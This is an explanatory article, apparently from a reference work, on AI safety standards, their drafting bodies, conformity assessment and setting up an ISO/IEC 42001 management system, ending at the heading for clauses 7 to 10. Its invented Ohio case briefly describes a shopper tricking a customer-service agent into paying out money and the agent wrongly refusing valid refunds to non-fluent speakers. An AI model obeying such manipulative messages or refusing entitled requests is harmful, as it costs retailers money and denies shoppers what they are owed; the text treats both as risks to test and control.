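# Safety and risk assessment standards for AI development

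## What a safety standard is and how conformity is shown

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety standard is a document in which a recognised body sets, by consensus, requirements or guidance for finding, assessing, reducing and recording the risks of AI systems. Committees of company engineers, officials, academics and consumer groups write these documents under the rules of organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Most standards are voluntary, but they gain force when a law refers to them or a customer writes one into a contract. A developer conforms to a standard by fulfilling its requirements, and conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating that it has done so.

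### Standards, guidelines, policies, laws and audits

ISO defines a standard as "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", for common and repeated use, which is narrower than the everyday sense of almost any rule of good practice. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts this definition with the agency's own guidelines. ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for AI, meets both conditions, consensus and approval. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework does not, because NIST, though it consulted widely on the text, issued it on its own authority as a voluntary guideline and can revise it in the same way.

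OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a company policy that lists the dangerous capabilities OpenAI tests for and says what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI wrote the policy and can change it. The EU AI Act is a law that requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a risk management system. The provider is whoever develops the system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The Act leaves most of the technical detail to standards. An audit is an activity in which, for example, a certification body sends people to compare a developer's records with ISO/IEC 42001.

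### Who writes AI standards

The members of ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are national standards bodies, one per country. The two organisations run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 handles AI. SC 42 was set up in 2017 and, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), first met in April 2018. Its five working groups cover foundations, data, trustworthiness, applications and computational methods, and it shares further groups with other committees, including one on software testing and one on conformity assessment. ISO's committee page also lists outside organisations in liaison with SC 42, such as Consumers International, the OECD and MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. These organisations can comment on drafts but cannot vote.

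In Europe the corresponding committee is JTC 21, run jointly by the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. It is writing the standards the European Commission requested to support the EU AI Act. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity. According to *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022), national standards bodies appoint the committee's experts, typically charge their members a fee, and do not pay the experts for their time. Critics say that large technology companies dominate the process as a result. The fees and unpaid work clearly favour organisations that can keep staff on the committee for years, though this does not prove that large companies dominate it.

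NIST is a measurement agency within the US Department of Commerce and does not regulate AI. In American standards work, government agencies are one group of participants among many. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory writes guidelines and contributes to SC 42's projects. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), despite the name, mainly tests models: it has voluntary agreements with frontier developers, the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, for access before release. The centre's position was unsettled in late 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) described a body with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. About two weeks later came NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which calls the centre CAISSI and invites public comment on a draft document,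 so some of its written work continues. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI; "uplift" is the extra ability that a user gains from a model.)

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) represents the United States in ISO and runs SC 42's secretariat. It accredits organisations that write standards, after checking that their procedures are open and balanced, but does not write standards itself. One of these organisations is INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, which also prepares the American position on SC 42's drafts. A US developer that wants to influence an ISO standard on AI would normally start with INCITS. ANSI's accreditation of INCITS covers only how INCITS drafts documents and is separate from the accreditation of certification bodies described below.

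### From proposal to publication

AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* identifies six broad stages that all standards developers share, though their procedures differ. The most important version for AI is in the joint directives of ISO/IEC (2026), in force since 5 October 2026. In the table, a P-member is a national body that has committed to participate actively in the committee.

| Stage | What happens | Time | Condition for moving on |
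|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | P-members vote on whether to start the project | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair so decides | Two-thirds of voting P-members in favour, and at least four or five of them (depending on the committee's size) name experts |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a working draft | No fixed period | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | National bodies comment on a committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks per draft | Consensus of the P-members, as the chair judges it |
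| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final draft | 6 weeks | Same as for enquiry |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks | None |

ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantive issues from any important group with a stake in the result, so it need not be unanimous. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but the objector cannot veto the work.

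The enquiry is usually an outsider's best chance to read a draft and send comments through a national body. A draft can pass one of the enquiry's two voting tests and fail the other. If only 30 P-members vote, with 21 in favour and 9 against, the draft passes the first test with 70 per cent in favour but fails the second because 30 per cent of the votes are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. A draft that passes and needs no technical change can skip the final vote. At the final vote, the committee may accept or reject the text but may not alter its technical content.

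For a project that goes through every stage, the consultation and voting periods add up to at least 34 weeks, or 38 with the usual 12-week ballot on the proposal. Drafting takes most of the remaining time. SC 42 approved the project plan for ISO/IEC 42001 in October 2020, and the standard came out in December 2023. That is close to the limit that now applies to every project. Under new rules summarized by ISO (2026), the central office cancels a project that does not reach the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. Frontier developers release several generations of models in that time.

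On the European route, the Commission also requests the standard at the start and assesses the finished text at the end. The process has been slow. The Commission adopted its request for AI standards in May 2023 and asked for delivery by 30 April 2025, but JTC 21 missed that deadline. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft standard on quality management for the EU AI Act (prEN 18286), went out for enquiry in October 2025, and the formal vote closed in June 2026. Seeking agreement takes time, and Pouget and colleagues point out that a working group may also drop material that proves too controversial, which can leave a standard that covers less than the Commission asked for.

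NIST is trying to shorten the early stages of standards development, though the later votes would still take as long as before. In its "Zero Drafts" pilot, the agency picks a topic, publishes an outline, gathers comments from people who may never sit on a standards committee, and then submits a nearly complete text to a standards body. The pilot covers two topics: documenting datasets and models, and testing and evaluating AI.

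### "Shall", "should" and the four kinds of standard

The verbs in a standard show what a developer must do. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. "May" gives permission, and "can" states a possibility. Drafters follow these meanings strictly. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system says that a system "may" adapt after deployment. When CEN copied the definition, it changed "may" to "can", because "may" in a standard would have given the system permission to adapt.

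Standards mark requirements with the word "shall", and an auditor records a nonconformity only when one of these is not met. Under the CEN draft, for instance, the provider "shall determine the scope of the quality management system", which includes deciding which AI systems it covers, and an auditor can ask to see the result. The same draft has an annex on consulting people about their fundamental rights, but the drafters labelled it "informative" rather than "normative", so it explains a procedure without adding a requirement. Some standards, such as ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management, contain only guidance, so a developer cannot meaningfully be certified against them.

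Standards also differ in what they are about, and four kinds come up repeatedly in work on AI:

- A terminology standard fixes the meaning of words. ISO/IEC 22989 does so for AI, and CEN took its definitions of training, inference and prediction from it.
- A management system standard concerns how an organisation runs its policies, roles, processes and reviews. ISO/IEC 42001 is the one for AI.
- A process standard sets out the steps of a piece of work, as ISO/IEC 5338 does for the life cycle of an AI system.
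- A test method standard specifies how to measure a property so that different laboratories get comparable results. ISO/IEC 4213 covers performance metrics for tasks such as classification, and the ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its failures.

In older fields, standards often pair a test method with a limit, such as the concentration of lead above which a food product fails. Pouget and colleagues doubt that the drafters of AI standards can supply such numbers, because the products vary too much and nobody has decades of experience with them. Bisconti and Galisai add that the tolerable error depends on the use, since a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be too high for medical diagnosis. They want general AI standards to specify methods and separate sector standards to set the thresholds.

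Until those thresholds exist, conformity assessment depends heavily on process and expert judgement. According to CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report by JTC 21, European assessors used to insist on examining a medical software manufacturer's full quality system, reasoning that nobody can test software exhaustively. The argument applies at least as well to AI models, but examining process does not replace testing, since a careful organisation can still release an unsafe product.

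### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety standards depend on three linked terms, which the CEN draft defines in a typical way. Harm is injury or damage to health, interference with a person's fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

When a developer uses the records of a firm that seldom hired women to train a program that ranks job applicants, those records are a hazard. The harm occurs when the program ranks a qualified woman too low and she misses an interview as a result. To estimate the risk, the developer has to judge how often this will happen and how severe the harm will be. Severity need not be a number. For harm to rights, CEN's drafters consider the scale of the harm, whether anyone can remedy it, and whether it affects children or others whom the system puts at particular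 risk.

### Who does the checking

CEN and CENELEC use ISO's definition of conformity assessment as a demonstration that specified requirements "are fulfilled", and add that the attempt can fail. Testing, inspection and certification are forms of conformity assessment. The value of a result depends a good deal on who obtained it.

In a first-party assessment, the developer examines itself or pays a consultant to do so on its behalf, so what a company calls an "external review" may still be first-party. In a second-party assessment, the examiner is someone with an interest in the product, typically a customer, such as a bank that inspects a supplier's testing records before buying a model. A third-party assessor is independent of both sides. The EU AI Act uses first-party and third-party assessments. Depending on the system, the provider carries out the assessment internally or turns to a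 notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated.

Independence does not guarantee competence, and a buyer can seldom judge a certification body's skill. Accreditation exists to answer this. An accreditation body examines the certification body, which in turn examines the developer, and a separate standard applies at each link. For a certificate on an AI management system the chain looks like this:

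| Organisation | Standard it must meet | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | Other accreditation bodies, under international agreements |
| Certification body | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | The accreditation body |
| Developer | ISO/IEC 42001 | The certification body |

Bodies that certify products work to ISO/IEC 17065, which CEN and CENELEC regard as the preferred standard for third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems. Accreditation bodies test the competence of certification bodies. For example, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service accredits the certification body BSI. A firm can sell certificates without accreditation, and its work may be sound, but no accreditation body has tested its competence.

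### Criteria and checks against criteria

The CEN draft defines an audit as a systematic, independent process in which an auditor gathers evidence and uses it to judge, without bias, how far the developer meets the "audit criteria". The auditor therefore needs criteria before starting, and a standard supplies them.

A developer can follow a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 without an outside audit, but outsiders then have only its word that it does. An auditor can also examine a developer against a statute, a contract or the developer's own safety framework instead of a standard. If the criteria are the developer's own, a company that promised little can pass easily. A government that orders audits of AI developers must therefore also decide what criteria the auditors will use.

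## Which standards exist and which apply to a given developer

Developers will find far more AI standards than they can use. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, counted 44 published standards and 48 in development at the international committee SC 42 in July 2026, plus 18 published and 35 in development at the European committee JTC 21. Many cover narrow subjects, such as a taxonomy of computer vision tasks, and a typical developer needs no more than ten.

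### The main documents and their stages

The letters in a document's number show its stage of development or its type. At ISO, "AWI" marks an approved project, "CD" a committee draft, "DIS" a draft at the enquiry stage and "FDIS" a final draft. The numbers of European drafts begin with "prEN". A technical report (TR) contains only information, while a technical specification (TS) can set requirements on a subject that is still developing. ISO issues a publicly available specification (PAS) when there is an urgent market need.

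In the table, "possible" means that a document contains requirements an outside assessor could check. The last column covers the EU AI Act and US state laws on AI. If a draft's stage is marked with an earlier date, the draft may have advanced since then.

| Document | Issuer | Stage in December 2026 | What it covers | Basis for a certificate? | Reference in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC | Published 2023 | Management system for AI | Yes | Colorado's 2024 AI law named it |
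| ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO/IEC | Published 2023 | Risk management | No, guidance | None |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | ISO/IEC | Published 2025 | Impact of a system on people and society | No, guidance | None |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | ISO/IEC | Published 2025 | Bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001 | Not for developers | None |
| ISO/IEC 42007 | ISO/IEC | Enquiry draft; comments closed 3 November | Design of conformity assessment schemes | No, guidance | None |
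| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 and -8 | ISO/IEC | Approved projects (mid-2026) | Red-teaming; quality of text generators | Not yet | None |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | ISO/IEC | Published 2024 | AI and functional safety | No, report | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 to -3 | ISO/IEC | Committee drafts (mid-2026) | AI and functional safety, with requirements | Not yet | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO | Published 2024, due for revision | AI in road vehicles | Possible | None |
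| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Issued 2023 | Risk management | No | Colorado's 2024 law named it; Texas's 2025 law names its generative AI profile |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | NIST | Preliminary draft | AI and cybersecurity | No | None |
| EN 18286 | CEN and CENELEC | Published July 2026 | Quality management for providers of high-risk AI | Possible | Written for the EU AI Act |
| prEN 18228, 18229-1 to -3, 18283, 18284, 18285 | CEN and CENELEC | Drafts (July 2026) | Risk; logging, transparency and oversight; bias; datasets; conformity assessment | Not yet | Written for the EU AI Act |
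| prEN 18282 | CEN and CENELEC | At enquiry since May; publication planned for January 2027 | Cybersecurity of high-risk AI | Not yet | Written for the EU AI Act |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Published December 2025 | Baseline security for AI | Possible | None |

EN 18286 was the first of the standards written for the EU AI Act to be published. When it came out, it gave no presumption of conformity because the Commission still had to recognise it, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy.

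AI certificates mostly cover how a company manages its work, but SC 42 has begun to look at the product as well. In February, ISO (2026) listed a proposed standard on conformity assessment of an AI system's "functional correctness", meaning whether it gives right answers. The draft ISO/IEC 42007 would guide people who design conformity assessment schemes. *International Standards on AI*, an overview from the international legal metrology body OIML, encourages OIML member states to comment on that draft.

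### Four questions for choosing

Legal duties come first, because a certificate for a voluntary standard does not replace them. Customers' requirements come second, and the developer's own need for a method comes third. A developer can narrow the list of standards by answering four questions in order.

1. What is the developer building? If the AI controls a machine or a vehicle, the safety standards for that machine apply, and the AI documents supplement them. A company that trains a general-purpose model needs different tests from one that builds an application on somebody else's.
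2. Who will use it, and on whom? The same ranking software is an ordinary product when it sorts news articles and a high-risk AI system under EU law when it sorts job applicants. Large corporate customers may also want a certificate.
3. Where will the developer sell it? The EU AI Act applies to a foreign company that places a system on the EU market. In the United States, contracts and state laws matter more, and China has mandatory standards of its own.
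4. Is the model at the frontier? If so, the general standards leave out its most severe risks, and the developer also needs a frontier safety framework.

The answers can change after release, so a developer should revisit the questions when it enters a new market or finds that customers are using the product for a new purpose.

### Three invented cases

**A hiring tool sold in the EU.** A firm of forty people in Lyon sells software that ranks job applicants. This is a high-risk use, so all the European standards in the table are relevant except the ETSI baseline, which is optional. The firm can build its quality management system on EN 18286 now. The standards for risk management, data, bias, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity are still drafts, which the firm can follow at the risk that they change. CEPA notes that the EU has postponed some of the most demanding duties for high-risk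 systems until 2027 and 2028. In the meantime, the firm can use the methods in ISO/IEC TS 12791, published in 2024, to treat unwanted bias in classification and regression, but doing so gives no presumption of conformity.

The firm does not need an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to sell in the EU. CEPA expects companies to adopt both the ISO and the European standards because customers around the world recognise the ISO certificate, but it warns that small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors. A firm of this size should spend first on EN 18286, which closely follows its legal duties, and add the ISO certificate if customers insist on it.

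A company in Ohio sells US retailers a customer-service agent that answers shoppers' questions and issues refunds. The agent runs on another company's model. No general US law prescribes a standard for such a product, so NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, with its 2024 profile for generative AI, is the natural starting point. Following the profile also has some legal value, because Texas's 2025 AI law counts substantial compliance with it in a company's defence.

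The most pressing risk here is probably fraud, since a shopper could write a message that tricks the agent into paying out money. The framework has little detail on the engineering needed to stop this. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body for telecommunications, is more specific. It requires developers to give a system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to assess the risk of each. For this agent, that could mean capping refunds at the value of the order and blocking access to other shoppers' accounts. The standard has no legal force in Ohio, but it is free to download and a retailer can write its provisions into a contract. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is worth the cost only if retailers ask for one. If the company later sells in Germany, the EU AI Act will require it to make sure shoppers know they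 are dealing with an AI, although customer service is not in itself a high-risk use.

**A laboratory offers a frontier model**, one of the most capable, to businesses and the public in most countries. None of the published standards in the table covers how to judge whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, so the laboratory needs its own frontier safety framework for that. Its main reference for its EU duties is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is not a standard. In mid-2026, ISO's project on red-teaming had only just begun, and a specification on the risks of generative AI, ISO/IEC TS 25568, was at the committee stage.

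The European draft standards for high-risk systems affect the laboratory mainly through its customers. A customer that turns the model into a hiring tool becomes the provider of that tool and will ask the laboratory for test results and documentation. Business customers may also expect an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. CEPA reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud already hold one, but that it does not guarantee that a model cannot be misused. If the laboratory publishes the model's weights, the ETSI baseline also requires it to release cryptographic hashes, short codes that recipients can use to check that nobody has altered the files.

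### Machines and road vehicles

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as a sensor that stops a press when a hand comes near. Engineers normally specify such a function completely and then show that it will seldom fail, which is hard to do for a model that has learned its behaviour from data. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) distinguishes three situations:

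- AI performs the safety function itself, as when a camera system recognises the hand.
- A conventional safety function guards equipment that AI controls, as when a fixed limiter caps the speed of a robot.
- Engineers use AI to design the safety function, for instance to write the limiter's code.

The conventional guard is usually the easiest to defend, because nobody has to predict what the model will do.

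TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), will have one part for requirements, one for guidance and one for examples. Comments on the draft of Part 3, which covers the examples, closed on 11 April 2026. According to the proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, existing functional safety standards do not fully address AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. Manufacturers will still need those standards, because TS 22440-1 is meant to be used with them.

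ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to all series-production road vehicles except mopeds. It addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate model outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults. A manufacturer can use it to build an argument that the AI creates no unreasonable risk. It does not cover how to develop AI outside the vehicle, such as a roadside system that detects pedestrians, or go into the details of deep neural networks.

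ISO has marked the specification for revision. In February 2026 it listed proposals for two new parts, also as publicly available specifications. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) covers definitions, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) covers general requirements. By the time ISO registered them on 7 October, both had become projects for full International Standards. Under ISO's 36-month limit, they have until about October 2029 to reach the approval stage, so carmakers may rely on the 2024 text for several more years.

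Developers in other sectors should also check for standards from committees other than SC 42. The February list includes proposals on AI that analyses dental X-rays and on autonomous farm machinery, both from committees that specialise in those fields.

### Protection against attacks

CEN's draft European standard on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, covers attacks that exploit the way AI works and leaves ordinary IT security to other standards. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of five problems: tampering with training data, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs crafted to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This makes the draft workable for many kinds of system, but the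 assessor has to decide whether a justification is good enough.

CEN sent the draft to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date, and plans to publish it on 12 January 2027. EN 18286 took about nine months from enquiry to publication, so this draft may be published a few weeks later than planned.

The ETSI baseline applies to AI systems of every risk level, except those that academics build only for research. It has thirteen principles, covering everything from design to the disposal of data and models, and most of them mix requirements ("shall") with recommendations ("should"). For example, the baseline requires developers to document where they obtained public training data but only recommends that they use independent security testers. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the text to a UK government code of practice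 and to guidelines from British and American security agencies. A companion document, ETSI TS 104 216, explains how to evaluate a system against the baseline. The baseline is a European Standard, but it gives no presumption of conformity because no EU directive or regulation is attached to it. A provider of a high-risk system can start with the baseline now but should plan to move to EN 18282.

In the United States, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a draft supplement to NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI, and it suits a company that already runs its security programme on that framework. NIST has renamed the project, and its *Cyber SI Profile* lists the status as "Reviewing Comments", so a contract should not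 yet treat the draft as settled. On 9 November, NIST (2026) also released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents and ways to mitigate them, open for comment until 18 December. The Ohio company could use it to plan its tests, though it defines terms and sets no requirements.

### China, the United Kingdom and Singapore

Some of China's national standards are binding. The prefix "GB" marks a mandatory standard and "GB/T" a recommended one. GB 45438-2025, in force since September 2025, specifies how to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in a file's metadata. GB/T 45654-2025 sets security requirements for generative AI services, including their training data and outputs. Although it is formally a recommendation, regulators will probably use it to judge any company that offers such a service to the Chinese public.

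The United Kingdom relies on its existing regulators and has no general AI law. BSI adopts many international documents under British numbers, so a British customer may ask for "PD ISO/IEC TR 5469" and mean the ISO/IEC report. BSI is a member of CEN, whose rules require members to adopt European standards unchanged as national standards. EN 18286 therefore becomes a British standard, although the law it supports does not apply in Britain.

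Singapore favours voluntary governance and testing, according to CEPA. Its best-known instrument is AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit that the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in 2022. A company can run the tests on its own system, which makes the result a first-party assessment.

### Overlaps and crosswalks

These documents overlap considerably, especially on risk. ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework, prEN 18228 and the ETSI baseline all call for a developer to identify and address its risks, and one well-kept risk register can supply evidence for all four. A crosswalk, which is a table that matches the sections of one document with those of another, helps a developer find these overlaps. One of NIST's first two crosswalks matched its framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 23894. The other compared the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI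 with those in several documents, including an OECD recommendation and the proposed EU AI Act.

A crosswalk matches passages that cover the same subject, even if their requirements differ. For example, NIST's framework calls for a way to inventory AI systems, while the ETSI baseline requires an inventory of assets and their interdependencies. A crosswalk would put both in the same row, but a company with a simple list of its AI products would satisfy only the NIST passage.

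Standards can also define the same term differently. ETSI's definition of "risk assessment" includes mitigating the threats, whereas ISO's general risk management standard treats mitigation as a separate step. Crosswalks go out of date too. NIST compared its framework with the proposed EU AI Act, and legislators changed the text before adopting it. A developer should therefore read both originals for every crosswalk row it relies on, note what the stricter one adds, and keep evidence for the addition.

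Even an accurate crosswalk has no legal force by itself. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not gain a presumption of conformity by matching that standard's clauses with those of EN 18286. European harmonised standards contain one kind of crosswalk that does have legal consequences. Annex ZA of prEN 18282, for example, matches the draft's clauses with the EU AI Act requirements they aim to cover. If the Commission cites the finished standard, the presumption will cover only those requirements.

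## Setting up an AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages the AI it develops, provides or uses. To conform, an organisation must meet all of clauses 4 to 10. It also selects the controls it needs from the 38 listed in Annex A, where a control is a measure that reduces or otherwise changes a risk. Annex B gives guidance on implementing them. India's edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), is identical to the international text. CEN also approved the text unchanged in March 2026, according to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), but this approval alone does not create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act.

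ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause numbers and much of its wording with ISO's other management system standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. A company that already follows one of them can reuse its procedures for audits, training and document control. The supply-chain company TVS SCS UK did this for an AI assistant. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how the company first matched the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 with its existing management systems, then aligned its data management and cybersecurity processes with those requirements.

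A company still has to choose its own methods. According to the OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system (ISO/IEC 42001)* (2026), the standard avoids specific guidance on management processes and lets organisations combine other standards with their own experience. Companies also don't have to work through the clauses in order, although most will find it convenient.

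Suppose the Ohio company that sells retailers a customer-service agent has 40 employees, and a large retailer now insists on a certificate.

### Scope, leadership and risk (clauses 4 to 6)

Under clause 4, the company identifies what affects its use of AI, including laws, contracts and the purpose of each system. It also determines its own role, which here is both provider of an AI product to retailers and customer of the firm that supplies the underlying model. It then lists the interested parties, such as retailers, shoppers and regulators, and decides which of their requirements the management system will address. The company uses these findings to write the system's scope, and a sensible scope here would be "design, operation and support of the customer-service agent".

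Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy that suits the company's purpose, provides a framework for setting objectives, and commits the company to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. Top management must also give someone the authority to ensure the management system conforms to the standard and to report on its performance. In a company of 40 people, this can be one person, perhaps the head of operations.

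Most of the analysis falls under clause 6. The company first sets risk criteria, which must separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then identifies risks, analyses their consequences and likelihood, compares the results with the criteria and decides which risks to treat first. Its method must give consistent and comparable results when people repeat it, so a form on which two managers would rate the same risk quite differently is not good enough. (A later section explains how to estimate a risk.)

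ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which may be positive or negative. This is broader than the definition used in product safety, which covers only harm. A note in clause 6 allows an organisation to use the definition common in its sector. The safety definition is usually clearer for a product that can hurt people.

To treat the risks, the company chooses controls, checks them against Annex A in case it has missed any, and writes a treatment plan. A designated manager must approve the plan and accept the residual risks. Clause 6 also calls for objectives, measurable where practicable, with a person responsible and a completion date for each. "By June, refuse no more than 3 per cent of valid refund requests" is easier to monitor than "Treat shoppers fairly" because the company can count the refusals.

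### Assessing effects on people

Clause 6 requires an AI system impact assessment, separate from the risk assessment. The company must determine how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment.

The two assessments overlap, because the risk assessment also has to cover consequences for individuals and societies. The more useful distinction between them is the starting point. A risk assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 identifies whatever might help or hinder the organisation's AI objectives, whereas an impact assessment begins with the people affected. techUK's *Why consider AI system impact assessments* separates them by task: impact assessments identify foreseeable effects, and risk assessments set strategies for mitigation. This division is not exact, since the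 guidance on impact assessment also has a clause on measures against harm.

In the example, a fraudster who tricks the agent into paying out money costs the retailer money, and the company may lose its contract. Any risk assessment would identify this risk. But the agent might also misunderstand a shopper with limited English and refuse a $60 refund the shopper is entitled to. If the shopper then gives up, the company loses nothing and the retailer keeps the $60. Only the impact assessment is likely to identify such cases, unless one of the company's objectives happens to cover them.

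*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) discusses the criticism that ISO and IEC documents describe risk from the organisation's perspective and so miss the EU AI Act's main concern, which is people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The impact assessment addresses part of this criticism, but the company only has to "consider" the results, so it could record the harm to shoppers and then accept it.

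ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, explains how to do the assessment. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes it as a method for examining an individual system, while ISO/IEC 42001 governs all of an organisation's AI activities. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), recommends that an organisation settle several matters before it begins:

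- when to assess, and which changes call for a new assessment;
- whether to cover the whole system or one component;
- who is responsible, and which groups to consult, such as security staff, lawyers and labour representatives;
- which uses count as "sensitive", meaning that they could have a significant adverse effect on people, and which uses laws, contracts or company policy restrict.

The assessors then describe the system, its data, its models and the place where it will operate. They identify the people affected and record benefits, harms and measures to address them. They also cover failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but the draft limits such misuse to what "readily predictable behaviour of intended users" can cause. That includes a shopper lying about a broken kettle, while an outsider breaking into the company's servers is a matter for the security assessment.

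A company with many systems does not have to assess every one in full. The draft suggests using a short assessment to identify high-risk systems, provided the company documents what it means by "high-risk".

*Impact Matters!* (2026) objects that ISO/IEC 42005 lists topics for an assessment but no concrete questions. This may well be a problem for a small company, although an annex contains an example template. According to BSI's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence (AI). AI system impact assessment*, the standard also has a taxonomy of harms and benefits, organised around factors such as fairness, reliability and privacy. The Ohio company could turn each factor into a question, such as "Which shoppers will the agent misunderstand most often?"

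### The Annex A controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A divides its 38 controls into nine groups.

| Group | Number of controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Document the data that a system uses |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Assess effects on individuals and groups |
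| A.6 System life cycle | 9 | Keep event logs while the system is in use |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| A.9 Use of AI | 3 | Keep use within the intended purpose |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities with suppliers and customers |

The controls use the word "shall", but Annex A states that an organisation need not use all of them and may design its own. A control therefore binds an organisation only once the organisation has decided that it is necessary. The guidance in Annex B uses "should", and an organisation does not have to justify departing from it.

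The statement of applicability records these decisions. It lists the necessary controls and gives the company's reason for including or excluding each control. A company may exclude a control if its risk assessment shows no need for it, or if no law or other external requirement calls for it. Excluding a control does not cancel a duty in the main clauses. Even if the Ohio company excluded all four controls on impact assessment, clause 6 would still require it to carry out an impact assessment.

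Three rows of the company's statement might look like this. The standard does not require the last two columns, but they make the statement much easier to use and audit.

| Control | Decision and reason | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Included: the agent could pay a fraudster or refuse a valid claim | Head of engineering | Test plan, release criteria, results of all test runs, signed release decisions |
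| A.8.3 External reporting | Included: shoppers whom the agent wrongly refuses have no obvious way to complain | Head of support | Report form in the chat window, log of reports and replies |
| A.7.6 Data preparation | Excluded: the company does not train or fine-tune the model, and the agent reads order records unaltered | Head of engineering | System diagram, contract with the model's supplier, instruction to reopen the decision before any fine-tuning |

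For the control on verification and validation, suppose the company writes 400 valid refund requests, half in fluent English and half in the English of people still learning it, and requires the agent to approve at least 97 per cent. In the first run, the agent approves 198 of the 200 fluent requests and 191 of the 200 learners' requests. The overall rate of 97.25 per cent is a pass, but the company applies the limit to each half separately because the impact assessment had identified language as a likely source of unfair refusals. The agent approved only 95.5 per cent of the learners' requests, so the head of engineering holds back the release. After the engineers revise the agent's instructions, it approves 196 of the learners' requests, or 98 per cent, and no fewer of the fluent ones. The company keeps the failed run on file as evidence for an auditor that the control can stop a release.

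The company should check its reason for excluding the data preparation control. Annex B's examples of data preparation include cleaning, labelling and filling in missing values, and an auditor may ask whether anyone does this to the retailers' records. If an engineer corrects product names before the agent reads them, the stated reason is wrong and the company should include the control. The test requests are also data, but the guidance on verification and validation already covers the selection of test data.

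None of the 38 controls caps refunds, but the company can add its own control that does, with a reason, an owner and evidence like the others.

### Running and checking the system (clauses 7 to 10)

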